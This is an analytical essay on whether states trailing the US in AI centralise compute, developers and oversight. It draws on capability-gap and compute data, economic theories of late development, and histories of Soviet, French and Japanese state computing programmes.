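# How states that trail in AI organise computing power, labs and oversight

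## Which states trail in AI, and what centralisation means

Nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States. Chinese companies are some months behind, and every other country is further behind or has no contender. Governments in the trailing countries have responded by spending public money, setting up shared computing centres, favouring particular companies and making new rules. Observers often claim that trailing states will centralise control of AI more than the leader does. Testing that claim requires establishing which states are behind and by how much, and defining central control.

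### Models, compute and developers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A computer sets the parameters during training, first by adjusting them to make better predictions across vast amounts of text and other data, and then through further practice on particular tasks. Training is a single huge computing job, while running the finished model to produce answers takes computing power for as long as people keep using it.

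Compute means the computing power that both activities use, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. A developer is the company or institute that trains a model, and it need not own any chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have rented nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI.

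A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, as better ones appear. Lawmakers want a more definite threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 AI safety law, sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

### Leader, close follower, distant followers

The United States leads in AI. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 onwards was American, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. China is the close follower, and its developers' best models match American ones some months later. Every other state is a distant follower, and these states differ widely.

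*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines this third group, the AI middle powers, as places that host no frontier developer but still have some say, as a market or a rule-maker, over how companies deploy their models. The twenty include Japan, Germany, India, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the European Union (EU). Schwab and colleagues write that each "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

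A state counts as trailing if, on published estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's compute threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the boundary cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but they use too little compute to reach the threshold, so both countries stay in the sample.

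The line is a rough measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, which is also under the line. For Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba released a month later, the estimate is 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI marks both figures as speculative, but classifying states by compute alone could easily have put China among the middle powers in 2025, which would be an implausible result. The United Kingdom is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its head office in London, and Epoch AI lists its models under both the UK and the United States. Schwab and colleagues still count the UK as a middle power, presumably because DeepMind's parent company is American.

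*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which is everyone else. That division suits the paper's subject, the risk that a producer cuts off its customers, as Washington did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. It is simpler than using three groups but suits the question of catching up less well, because it groups China, which trails, with the United States. China can train strong models of its own, while Chile, which also trails, cannot. If trailing pushes governments towards central control, there is no reason to expect the same push in China and Chile.

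### How far behind China is on tests

In late November 2026 the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Points on an index mean little by themselves, so analysts usually measure the gap by how long ago American developers had a model as good as China's best today. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between two slightly earlier models, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could reach nine months as American companies and officials close off sources of chips and data. These figures are close to the earlier record. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the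 end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Other published figures appear to contradict these. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March and described the gap as effectively closed (The News International, *US China AI gap hits near zero, Stanford report shows*). In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*).

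Much of the conflict between these figures comes from the units they use. The Stanford figure rests on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 points for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese. Arena's scale works like a chess rating, with an arbitrary zero point, so the gap is meaningful in points but not as a percentage. A lead of 39 points implies that voters prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That lead is modest, but it measures which answers people like, and a user with an everyday question may not notice what the stronger model could do with a hard one. Bloomberg's 3% is the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a test called LiveBench. If most good models already pass most of the questions, a small difference in score can represent many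 months of work.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones across 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The most likely explanation is that developers, deliberately or not, train on material that resembles the public tests. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, but not all open-weight models are, and some headline figures confuse the two groups. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 is for open-weight models.

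Estimates of the gap depend on who tests and when. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and reported a widening gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis saw a steady gap over the same period. The suspicion is fair, but eight months is also roughly what the private tests suggest. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). The gap also changes with each strong release, shrinking after a Chinese one and growing after an American one. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for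 late 2026.

Nobody seems to publish a comparable running figure for the distant followers. Counts of models give some idea. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30, by the Stanford count that The News International reports. Of the 64 top large language models (the kind behind chatbots), just one is European, as Keynes notes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*

### How concentrated compute is

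The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share of each year's new supply rose from 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data. India has 1.6%, according to ABP Live's 2026 Hindi explainer on the chips and electricity behind AI. The gap also shows at individual sites. A new data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, full of chips from the Chinese company Huawei, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

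Most states have no AI data centres. Researchers at Oxford University found them in only 33 countries in 2025, and only 24 of those had chips fit for training advanced models, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*. Their later tally of large AI computing hubs, cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*, attributes 87 to American companies, 39 to Chinese companies and six to European companies.

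Published shares of compute also disagree, mostly because they count different things. China received 18% of the chips supplied, but its chips are weaker, so Banyan Hill puts its share of computing power under 10%. Another widely quoted set of shares, which appears in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, gives the United States 75%, China 14 to 15% and the EU under 5%. It comes from an analysis of chip clusters rather than trade records. Woodward and Rogoyski say the United States and China together control about 90% of compute, while Epoch AI finds that 82% is located in the two countries. Much of that difference probably arises because American companies own data centres in other countries.

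A supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes about its own country figures. According to a White House statement cited by an analyst in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its July 2026 model, on servers in Thailand. A count by location would attribute that compute to Thailand. Smuggling makes country figures even less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard American AI chip, had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total compute, but the true figure could be less than half or more than twice as large.

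The Americans have far more compute, yet their lead is only some months. A calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, may explain why. As Heffernan summarises it, each further increase in compute adds less to the lead than one might expect, so a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should yield a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers then recover about half of that by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves about six and a half months, in line with the tests. The 13-month figure is a projection, and the role of distillation is disputed. Several Chinese labs deny relying on it, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

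Some indicators put China ahead. Its organisations received 74% of the world's AI patents in 2024, and it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that such advantages make China look strong but do little for frontier models. Electricity is of little use without advanced chips, which China lacks. As for talent, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. Qian's case is persuasive for the next year or two, but cheap electricity might matter more over a decade.

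### Five questions about centralisation

Centralisation is the degree to which one public authority owns, funds, allocates or commands a country's AI resources. It is easy to confuse with concentration. The world's AI compute is highly concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71%, but these companies compete with one another and buy their chips with their own and their investors' money. People also often assume that the Chinese government owns China's compute. Epoch AI labels compute as Chinese when companies based in China bought the chips, and it warns that the label does not imply government ownership.

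One score for a whole country would blur too much. Five questions separate the things that people tend to lump together.

1. **Who owns the compute?** The owner may be a ministry, a state company, a private firm at home or a foreign one. A country can host enormous data centres and own almost nothing in them.
2. **Who decides who uses it?** Owners can sell time on their chips, award it to applicants or reserve it for favoured users. A government that owns no chips can still decide a good deal, through licences or through conditions on subsidies.
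3. **How many developers does the state back?** It may support none, a single national champion (a company that it favours so that it can compete abroad) or a whole field. The sums can be the same in each case. What changes is whether officials or competitors pick the winner.
4. **Who can overrule whom on policy?** Industry ministries tend to want speed and security agencies tend to want caution. In some countries one office can settle the quarrel, and in others nobody can, so both policies go ahead.
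5. **Who can stop a model's release?** A regulator may have to approve a model before launch, or may only be able to act after harm has occurred. For most trailing states the power covers sales at home and not development, because the developer is abroad.

Centralisation is a matter of degree, and a state can be highly centralised on one question, such as computing power, and hardly at all on another. Regulators in Beijing have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Yet the Chinese state has not narrowed the field of AI developers to one or two. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Mint reports that the Chinese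 market has more than 1,100 language models and a price war so intense that the industry may not turn a profit until 2030.

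## Why economic theory expects latecomers to centralise

The claim that states centralise more when they are behind is older than AI. Economic historians made it about factories, banks and railways in nineteenth-century Europe, and growth economists later expressed parts of it mathematically. They give different reasons and expect latecomers to centralise different things.

### Banks, then the state

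The classic version comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Marx had held that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron thought this was half true. Germany did follow England in a broad sense, but latecomers start in different conditions, and he argued that these change how they industrialise as well as how fast.

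By the time a latecomer starts to industrialise, the best technology comes in large, expensive plants. The latecomer has few experienced entrepreneurs, and its savings are small and scattered among many owners, who often distrust industry. English factory owners had found their capital within their own firms and industries, but German firms needed far more money at the outset, so a larger institution had to collect the savings and choose where they went. The banks did this and also gave firms business guidance. Russia was further behind, and Gerschenkron thought only the state could raise enough capital there, by using taxes to move income from consumption to investment.

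He expected the state's role to be temporary. Once a very backward country had industrialised far enough, banks would take over from the government, and eventually firms would finance themselves. His argument is also limited to the supply and steering of capital, so it gives no reason, for example, to expect a latecomer to supervise new products more closely.

### How the argument did in later tests

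Barsby ran the first statistical test of Gerschenkron's theory in 1969, in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*. He tested three propositions: that later industrialisers grow faster, concentrate more on machinery and other producer goods, and get less help from rising farm productivity. He left out the proposition about banks and the state because it was harder to measure.

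Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, tested whether banks mattered most in moderately backward countries, as Gerschenkron's theory implies. They should have mattered less in England, which did not need them, and in very backward countries, where they were inadequate. Good compared bank assets with national output in eight countries during their industrial spurts. The growth rates fit the theory, with the ratio rising by 6.3% a year in Germany and 4.8% in Belgium, against 2.4% in England and 1.3% in Russia. The levels do not fit, because twenty years into the spurt bank assets were 16% of output in Germany, 30% in England and 23% in Russia. German banks grew quickly partly because they started from almost nothing.

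Good suggested that banks may have mattered for the guidance they gave rather than for their size. His data are consistent with this but cannot confirm it. His measure of backwardness, the date when a country's industrial spurt began, is also crude because it puts Denmark and Sweden in the same group as Russia.

Better evidence on the state's role is recent. *Financing Late Industrialization* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) studies the State Bank of the Russian Empire, which for its first three decades mostly gathered deposits and taxes in the provinces for the government's use. Sergei Witte, finance minister from 1892 to 1903, turned it into a source of cheap loans for industry. Banks tend to lend to factories that are already doing well, so simply comparing borrowers with other firms would mislead, and Suesse and Grigoriadis used distance instead. The State Bank had put its branches in provincial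 capitals for administrative reasons, and owners close to a branch had better access to the people who approved loans. Suesse and Grigoriadis matched 2,677 factories across the censuses of 1890 and 1908, and compared near and distant ones in provinces with and without a branch.

In 1890, before Witte's policy, being close to a branch made no measurable difference. By 1908, a factory 87 kilometres further from a branch had added about 9 horsepower less machinery, against an average increase of 58, and its revenue and productivity had also grown more slowly. The effect of distance on machinery was more than three times as large for factories with no commercial bank in their municipality, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for those with one. Incorporated companies, which could raise money from partners or shareholders, showed no such effect.

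This is close to what Gerschenkron described, with public credit making up for missing private credit. But the Russian state had created part of the gap. Its restrictions had slowed the growth of private banks, and a company charter often needed the Tsar's signature. Suesse and Grigoriadis do not argue that the loans were the best use of the money. The taxes that funded them fell heavily on the poor, and patronage influenced who got credit. Suesse and Grigoriadis add that Witte's purpose was to keep Russia a great power.

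Witte's state-led system was also partly decentralised. His officials often set the amount of lending for each region, but local branch managers chose the borrowers.

Latecomers had other routes too. Fohlin's *Mobilizing Money* compares finance in Europe, America and Japan a century ago. In his endorsement of the book, the economic historian Richard Sylla writes that national financial systems differed while growth outcomes were similar. If so, the Russian evidence supports the claim that state finance can help where private finance is absent, but not that a latecomer has to use it.

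### A model of catching up

Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, worked out when a country that is catching up gains from protecting its established firms and when it should stop. The final version of their paper appeared in 2006, and in 2017 Zilibotti, in *Growing and Slowing Down Like China*, restated the model around one equation:

a(t) = [η + γ·a(t−1)] / (1 + g)

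Here a(t) is the country's productivity in period t as a share of productivity at the world frontier, so a = 1 means it has fully caught up. The frontier grows at rate g, and dividing by 1 + g accounts for this growth. The letter η (eta) stands for the gain from imitating frontier technology, and γ (gamma) for how well the country builds on the technology it already has.

Imitation draws on the frontier's technology, so η does not shrink when a country is poor. Innovation builds on the country's own technology, so the equation multiplies γ by a. An η of 0.10 equals the whole productivity of a country at a = 0.1, but only an eighth of that of a country at a = 0.8. This advantage of being behind fades as a country catches up.

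Policy matters because it affects which firms survive. In the model, entrepreneurs work for two periods. Each has high or low ability, but nobody knows which until the first period ends. Young entrepreneurs have no savings and cannot borrow much, so they run small projects. Older ones can invest retained profits in large projects. Imitation depends on the size of the investment, since new equipment has the foreign technology built in, while innovation depends on ability.

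If a country keeps all its incumbents, good and bad, half of its firms are old and large, which makes η high, but average ability is no better than in the population. It can instead let weak incumbents fail and replace them with newcomers. If half of all entrepreneurs are able, this increases the share of firms run by able people from a half to five-eighths, so γ rises. But only a quarter of firms are then old and large, so η falls. The trade-off exists only because the young cannot borrow. With perfect credit markets, every firm could invest on a large scale, and the country could replace weak managers without reducing imitation.

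Governments encourage the first arrangement when they subsidise investment, limit competition or favour national champions. Backing incumbents gives faster growth as long as a is less than the gain in η divided by the loss in γ.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the frontier grows by 2% per period (g = 0.02). Backing incumbents gives η = 0.10 and γ = 0.85, and open selection gives η = 0.06 and γ = 0.96.

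Backing incumbents raises η by 0.04 and lowers γ by 0.11, so it is the faster policy when a is below 0.04/0.11, or about 0.36. After one period, a country that starts at a = 0.10 reaches (0.10 + 0.85 × 0.10)/1.02, or about 0.18, if it backs incumbents, but only 0.15 with open selection.

Catching up stops when a, the country's level relative to the frontier, no longer changes from one period to the next, which happens at a = η/(1 + g − γ). Under open selection that is 0.06/0.06 = 1, the frontier. A country that backs incumbents stops catching up at 0.10/0.17, or about 0.59. It then grows only as fast as the frontier, so the gap never closes.

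| Periods elapsed | Always back incumbents | Always open selection | Back incumbents for five periods, then open selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For ten periods, a government that backs its incumbents looks at least as successful as one that does not, so its results up to then give it no reason to change course. Backing incumbents early and then switching to open selection does best throughout, although by period 30 its lead over permanent open selection is only 0.02. With these numbers, early support brings a small, temporary gain, while failing to withdraw it causes a large, permanent loss. Other numbers would make the early gain bigger, but it would still be temporary as long as open selection takes the country all the way to the frontier.

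### Why a country gets stuck

A country may switch at the wrong moment. In the model, lenders choose between a known incumbent with savings and an unknown newcomer with none. Where competition is strong, incumbents earn little and lose their advantage early, so the country may move to open selection too soon and grow more slowly than it could, which is the model's argument for intervention. Where the government protects incumbents, their profits keep them attractive to lenders for too long. In the example, if lenders would abandon incumbents only at a = 0.65, the country stalls at 0.59 and never switches.

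Politics makes the trap more likely. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that firms that benefit from a policy can bribe politicians to keep it. These firms grow richer the longer the policy lasts. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) restate the argument in *Technology and Economic Development* and give the power of large incumbents as one explanation for the middle-income trap, in which countries grow quickly for some decades and then stop converging with rich ones. They also cite research showing that larger firms are more likely to have political connections and to survive, but less likely to innovate.

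Some economies show the pattern. Zilibotti followed nine of them from when their income per person passed 15% of the American level. South Korea and Taiwan kept converging for forty years or more. Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand slowed down. China was at 27% in 2016, around the level where others had slowed down.

Zilibotti also tested the model on 47 emerging economies between 1965 and 2014. He measured protection for incumbents by the number of official procedures needed to register a new firm. As expected, growth slowed as countries approached the American level. It slowed by about 0.9 percentage points for every ten points of catch-up in countries with many procedures, and by about 0.4 in countries with few. He found a similar result for corruption, which he treats as another sign of favours to insiders.

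These are correlations, as Zilibotti stresses. The data on procedures begin only in 2004, so he had to assume that a country's relative barriers in the 1960s resembled those of the 2000s. The difference between the two groups also loses statistical significance in one version that controls for education. More importantly, the evidence that protecting incumbents slows growth near the frontier is fairly consistent, but the evidence that it speeds growth far from the frontier is weak. The expectation that latecomers gain from centralising depends on the second claim. In the original study, countries with high barriers may have grown faster when they were far behind, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

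### What the centre can learn from others

Another reason for centralising, drawn from research on firms, concerns information. In *Technology, Information and the Decentralization of the Firm* (2007), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues asked whether a firm's owner or its manager should decide how to adopt a new technology. The manager knows more about the firm but has interests of her own. The owner knows only the public record of how the technology worked out for firms that adopted it earlier.

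In the model there are two methods of introducing the technology, and only one works in any given firm. The same method works in most firms, but suppose each firm has a 10% chance of being an exception. Suppose also that a manager left to decide succeeds 85% of the time. An owner whose firm is the first to adopt can only guess, and succeeds 50% of the time, so she should delegate to the manager. If one firm has gone before, copying it succeeds 82% of the time, which is still worse than delegating. If two firms have gone before and the same method worked for both, copying succeeds 89% of the time, so the owner should decide for herself. With many predecessors, her success rate approaches 90%.

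Latecomers therefore have reason to centralise because others have already run the experiment. A firm at the frontier has nobody to copy, so it must rely on the people closest to the problem. Centralisation does not always increase with the number of predecessors, however. With these numbers, an owner with three predecessors will centralise a little less often than an owner with two, because a single contrary case among the three makes the record too uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge such irregularities and focus their tests on the general tendency.

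The case for centralising is weaker when firms differ more from one another. If one firm in five were an exception, copying could succeed at most 80 times in 100, and the owner in the example should always leave the decision to the manager.

*Technology, Information and the Decentralization of the Firm* tests these ideas on three datasets of French and British firms from the 1990s. It measures decentralisation by whether French firms were organised into profit centres and by how much power managers in British firms had over hiring, according to Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*. In both countries, firms closer to the productivity of their industry's leader delegated more, as did younger firms and firms in more varied industries.

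The pattern is consistent, but delegation is also associated with other factors. The survey by Aghion and colleagues lists size, trust, skilled workers and strong competition, and a firm at the frontier may well have several of these. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) found that delegation helped the average firm in bad times, but they expected it to be the wrong choice in many other settings.

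None of this research tests whether the idea applies to governments. A ministry does not own the country's firms, and it often has goals other than the highest productivity, such as security or jobs. Still, part of the logic carries over. An official who wants to build a steel industry can study dozens of existing ones, but one who wants a frontier AI model can study only a handful of American companies, which are only some months ahead and keep much of what they know secret. The model gives a distant follower in an old industry a good reason to centralise, but the reason is much weaker for a close follower in a new one.

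### Rival explanations

A trailing state might centralise for reasons that have little to do with trailing, most obviously its political system. Gerschenkron's extreme case, Russia, was both an autocracy and a latecomer, and he had few cases with which to separate the effects of the two. China raises the same difficulty. Its government has issued Five-Year Plans since 1953, and *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes the latest, approved in March 2026, as binding on government bodies across the country. Beijing would plausibly plan its AI industry even if Chinese models were the best in the world.

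However, centralisation can change much faster than a political system does. Witte's lending began and ended under the same dynasty. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and in that time it has run a planned economy, privatised much of industry in the late 1990s and then given state bodies a larger role again in the 2008 stimulus. Zilibotti argues that the stimulus kept China on investment-led growth for too long. Under his model, insiders should have received less support by then, because China had already had years of rapid catch-up. The political system probably limits how far a government can centralise, but it cannot explain why governments change direction.

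Allan and Nahm studied green industry in China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to a summary by Jernite and colleagues, they found that governments tend to let companies lead, and to give them open-ended support, when a technology is uncertain and a few global firms dominate it. Targeted state direction is more common when the technology has settled and more firms compete. On this account, the same government might direct its solar industry closely and leave AI to its companies, so centralisation should vary more by technology than by country.

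Jernite and colleagues think the idea fits AI well. They estimate that companies with large stakes in AI make up about 38% of the value of the American stock market, counting the private developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 23% of the Chinese market, counted in roughly the same way. Since the start of 2025, 15 organisations in China have published open-weight models with at least 250 billion parameters, compared with four in the United States. These figures are rough, because the stock-market estimate leaves out Huawei, one of China's most important AI companies, for lack of a reliable valuation, and the model count leaves out American companies that keep their largest models private. But they suggest why Beijing can coordinate a field of competitors while Washington mostly bargains with a few giants. On this account, the number and size of the firms explain the difference, regardless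 of which country is ahead.

The last rival explanation for centralisation is foreign denial. When another government blocks the sale of an essential input such as advanced chips, companies cannot get it by paying more. Somebody has to ration the remaining supply and fund a domestic substitute, which may lose money for years. Governments are well placed to do both, and a leading state would have the same reason to act if it lost access to a vital input.

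The growth model also fits export controls badly, because it assumes that a latecomer can copy the frontier. Suppose that the controls halve the gain from imitation in the worked example, to 0.05 for backing incumbents and 0.03 for open selection. The point at which open selection becomes the faster policy falls from 0.36 to 0.18, and neither policy now gets a country past half of the frontier's productivity. With less to copy, the country should stop protecting incumbents sooner. A government that responds to export controls by concentrating its resources on a few favoured firms is therefore doing the opposite of what this model implies. It may still be right if Gerschenkron's argument applies, because building a chip industry from scratch needs capital on a scale that private investors may be unwilling to provide.

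The explanations also imply different outcomes if China caught up with the United States. Beijing should loosen its control if being behind causes centralisation, but not if the political system does. If US export controls are the cause, Beijing should loosen its control when Washington lifts them, whichever country is ahead at the time. We cannot currently tell from China which explanation is right, because it is behind, has a one-party government and faces export controls all at once. Japan and the United Kingdom trail by much more, but they are democracies and US allies, so a strong tendency to centralise there would be better evidence that being behind is the cause.

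## What earlier state programmes in computing achieved

Computers and chips are closer comparisons for AI than railways and steel mills. Several governments have tried to catch up with the United States in them, with results ranging from world leadership to machines that almost nobody wanted. In 1964 IBM, the American company that dominated the industry, announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. In 1966 the Soviet Union, France and Japan each began a state programme to close the gap. Japan later ran programmes for advanced chips and for a new kind of computer, and South Korea followed in memory chips.

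### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a family of compatible computers, which became known as Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin, who led the design stage, recalls the debate in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. In January 1967 an expert commission decided to reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that foreign software would run on the Soviet machines. This was sensible, because nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable software. Officials then took almost three years to choose between American, British and German designs. They chose IBM's at the end of 1969, partly because ordinary Soviet bookshops already sold translations of its manuals, and partly because the government did not find the foreign currency for a British or German licence in time.

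*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that by 1967 Soviet leaders accepted that their earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing. They turned to copying and ignored other options that leading scientists proposed. Bodrova and Kalinov attribute this partly to departments looking after their own interests and partly to a failure to see how much computers mattered.

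The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reports a Soviet cost estimate for the Ryad programme of 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate. IBM had spent about $5 billion developing the computers that Ryad copied. Soviet sources said that 300,000 people in the USSR and Eastern Europe were working on Ryad, compared with about 172,000 in the whole American computer industry.

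Production of the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers began in late 1972, three years behind schedule. A senior planner had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975, but the bloc built about 1,700, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Their memories held about a quarter of what the designers had intended. Factories were short of integrated circuits, and the military got first choice of the good ones.

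The Soviet state owned all the institutes and factories involved, yet the CIA could find no single authority with the power to coordinate them. For example, Levin's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* reports that the official behind Ryad wanted to create a lead institute by merging the existing Moscow institutes, but could neither persuade nor force their directors to agree.

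The CIA was studying an adversary and sometimes underestimated it. In 1973 it expected the bloc to build a few hundred Ryads in 1975, and later put the number at nearly 900. But even Levin, who defends the programme, concedes that the machines were unreliable and the enterprises poorly coordinated. He argues that Ryad still raised the whole industry to a higher level and gave it access to the best software of the time. That seems fair. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in an American computing journal, likewise describes Ryad as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable importance.

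The Soviet Ryad programme did not close the gap with Western computing. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s. It predicted that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, because compatibility with IBM's machines committed Soviet designers to following IBM from one generation to the next. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) still found the United States ahead in every field, by at least three years in internal memory and more than ten in fast disk storage. It attributed the lag to, among other things, a planning system that could not supply new parts when designs changed, secrecy that led teams to duplicate each other's work, and managers who had little reason to take risks.

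### France and Japan respond to American computers

Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul in 1966 to give France its own computer industry, and chose the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) as its champion. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, argues that the government set out to avoid an "arsenal" system, in which the state pays for a product, directs the work and then buys the result, as it might with weapons. The government nevertheless became the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII found some business abroad, including a design it licensed in 1970 to Hungary, which turned it into the smallest Ryad. In the mid-1970s the French government gave up on an independent champion and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, a company under American control.

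Peripherals, such as printers and disk drives, fared differently under the same plan. Mounier-Kuhn finds in *Les périphériques, un objet central* that public tenders and a variety of possible suppliers preserved competition. SPERAC, the firm closest to a national champion, did not last long.

Japan spent far less than the Soviet Union and funded several companies rather than one. In December 1966 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a five-year project to build a computer that would outperform the System/360. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023) puts the budget at 10 billion yen, about $28 million at the exchange rate of the time. A state laboratory received 1.5 billion yen, and the rest went to Hitachi, NEC and a software company.

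The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits MITI's initiative with new computers from Hitachi in 1967 and from Fujitsu and NEC in 1968. The project began only in December 1966, so it can hardly have contributed much to Hitachi's computers. The Japanese computer market also grew sixfold between 1965 and 1970, which gave the companies reason enough to invest.

### Japan's chip project

The next programme began with another scare about IBM. In 1974 news of IBM's Future System plan reached Japan. Okuyama, the president of a Japanese chip company, compares its effect to that of the Mongol invasions. People in the industry believed IBM would have one-million-bit memory chips by 1980. Japanese firms had just finished a chip of about 4,000 bits, and each new generation took them about three years, so they could expect to reach a million bits in 1988. Also in 1974, the Japanese government fully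 opened the market to imported integrated circuits under American pressure.

MITI responded with the VLSI project, which ran from 1976 to 1980 and was named after very large-scale integration, which means putting huge numbers of components on one chip. Five competitors, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, sent researchers to a joint laboratory, as did a state laboratory. The project cost about 70 billion yen over four years, and the government paid 29 billion of that, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*.

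Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, adds that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years from 1983. METI has an interest in presenting its predecessor favourably, and neither figure shows what the five companies would have achieved without the project. Still, given sales on that scale, the 29 billion yen seems well spent even if the project was responsible for only a small part of them.

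MITI let the collaboration end. A symposium report from the US National Academies records virtually no such collaboration during the 1980s, when Japanese companies were at their strongest. When the industry slumped in the 1990s, policymakers launched what Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, calls an "armada" of projects on the same model. The projects did not save Japan's lead in memory chips, which South Korea took in 1999.

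### The Fifth Generation project

MITI also tried to invent a new kind of computer through its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. The machines were meant to draw logical inferences, using many processors at once and programs written as statements of logic. The project was partly intended to answer the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54 billion yen, about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young engineers.

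Japan's Fifth Generation computers worked, but few people wanted them. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a disastrous failure and reports that MITI gave the software away with little response. Some computer scientists judged it more favourably, including Bibel (1992), whose *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for designing hardware and software. That praise is evidence of good research, but it doesn't show that the research led to a useful product.

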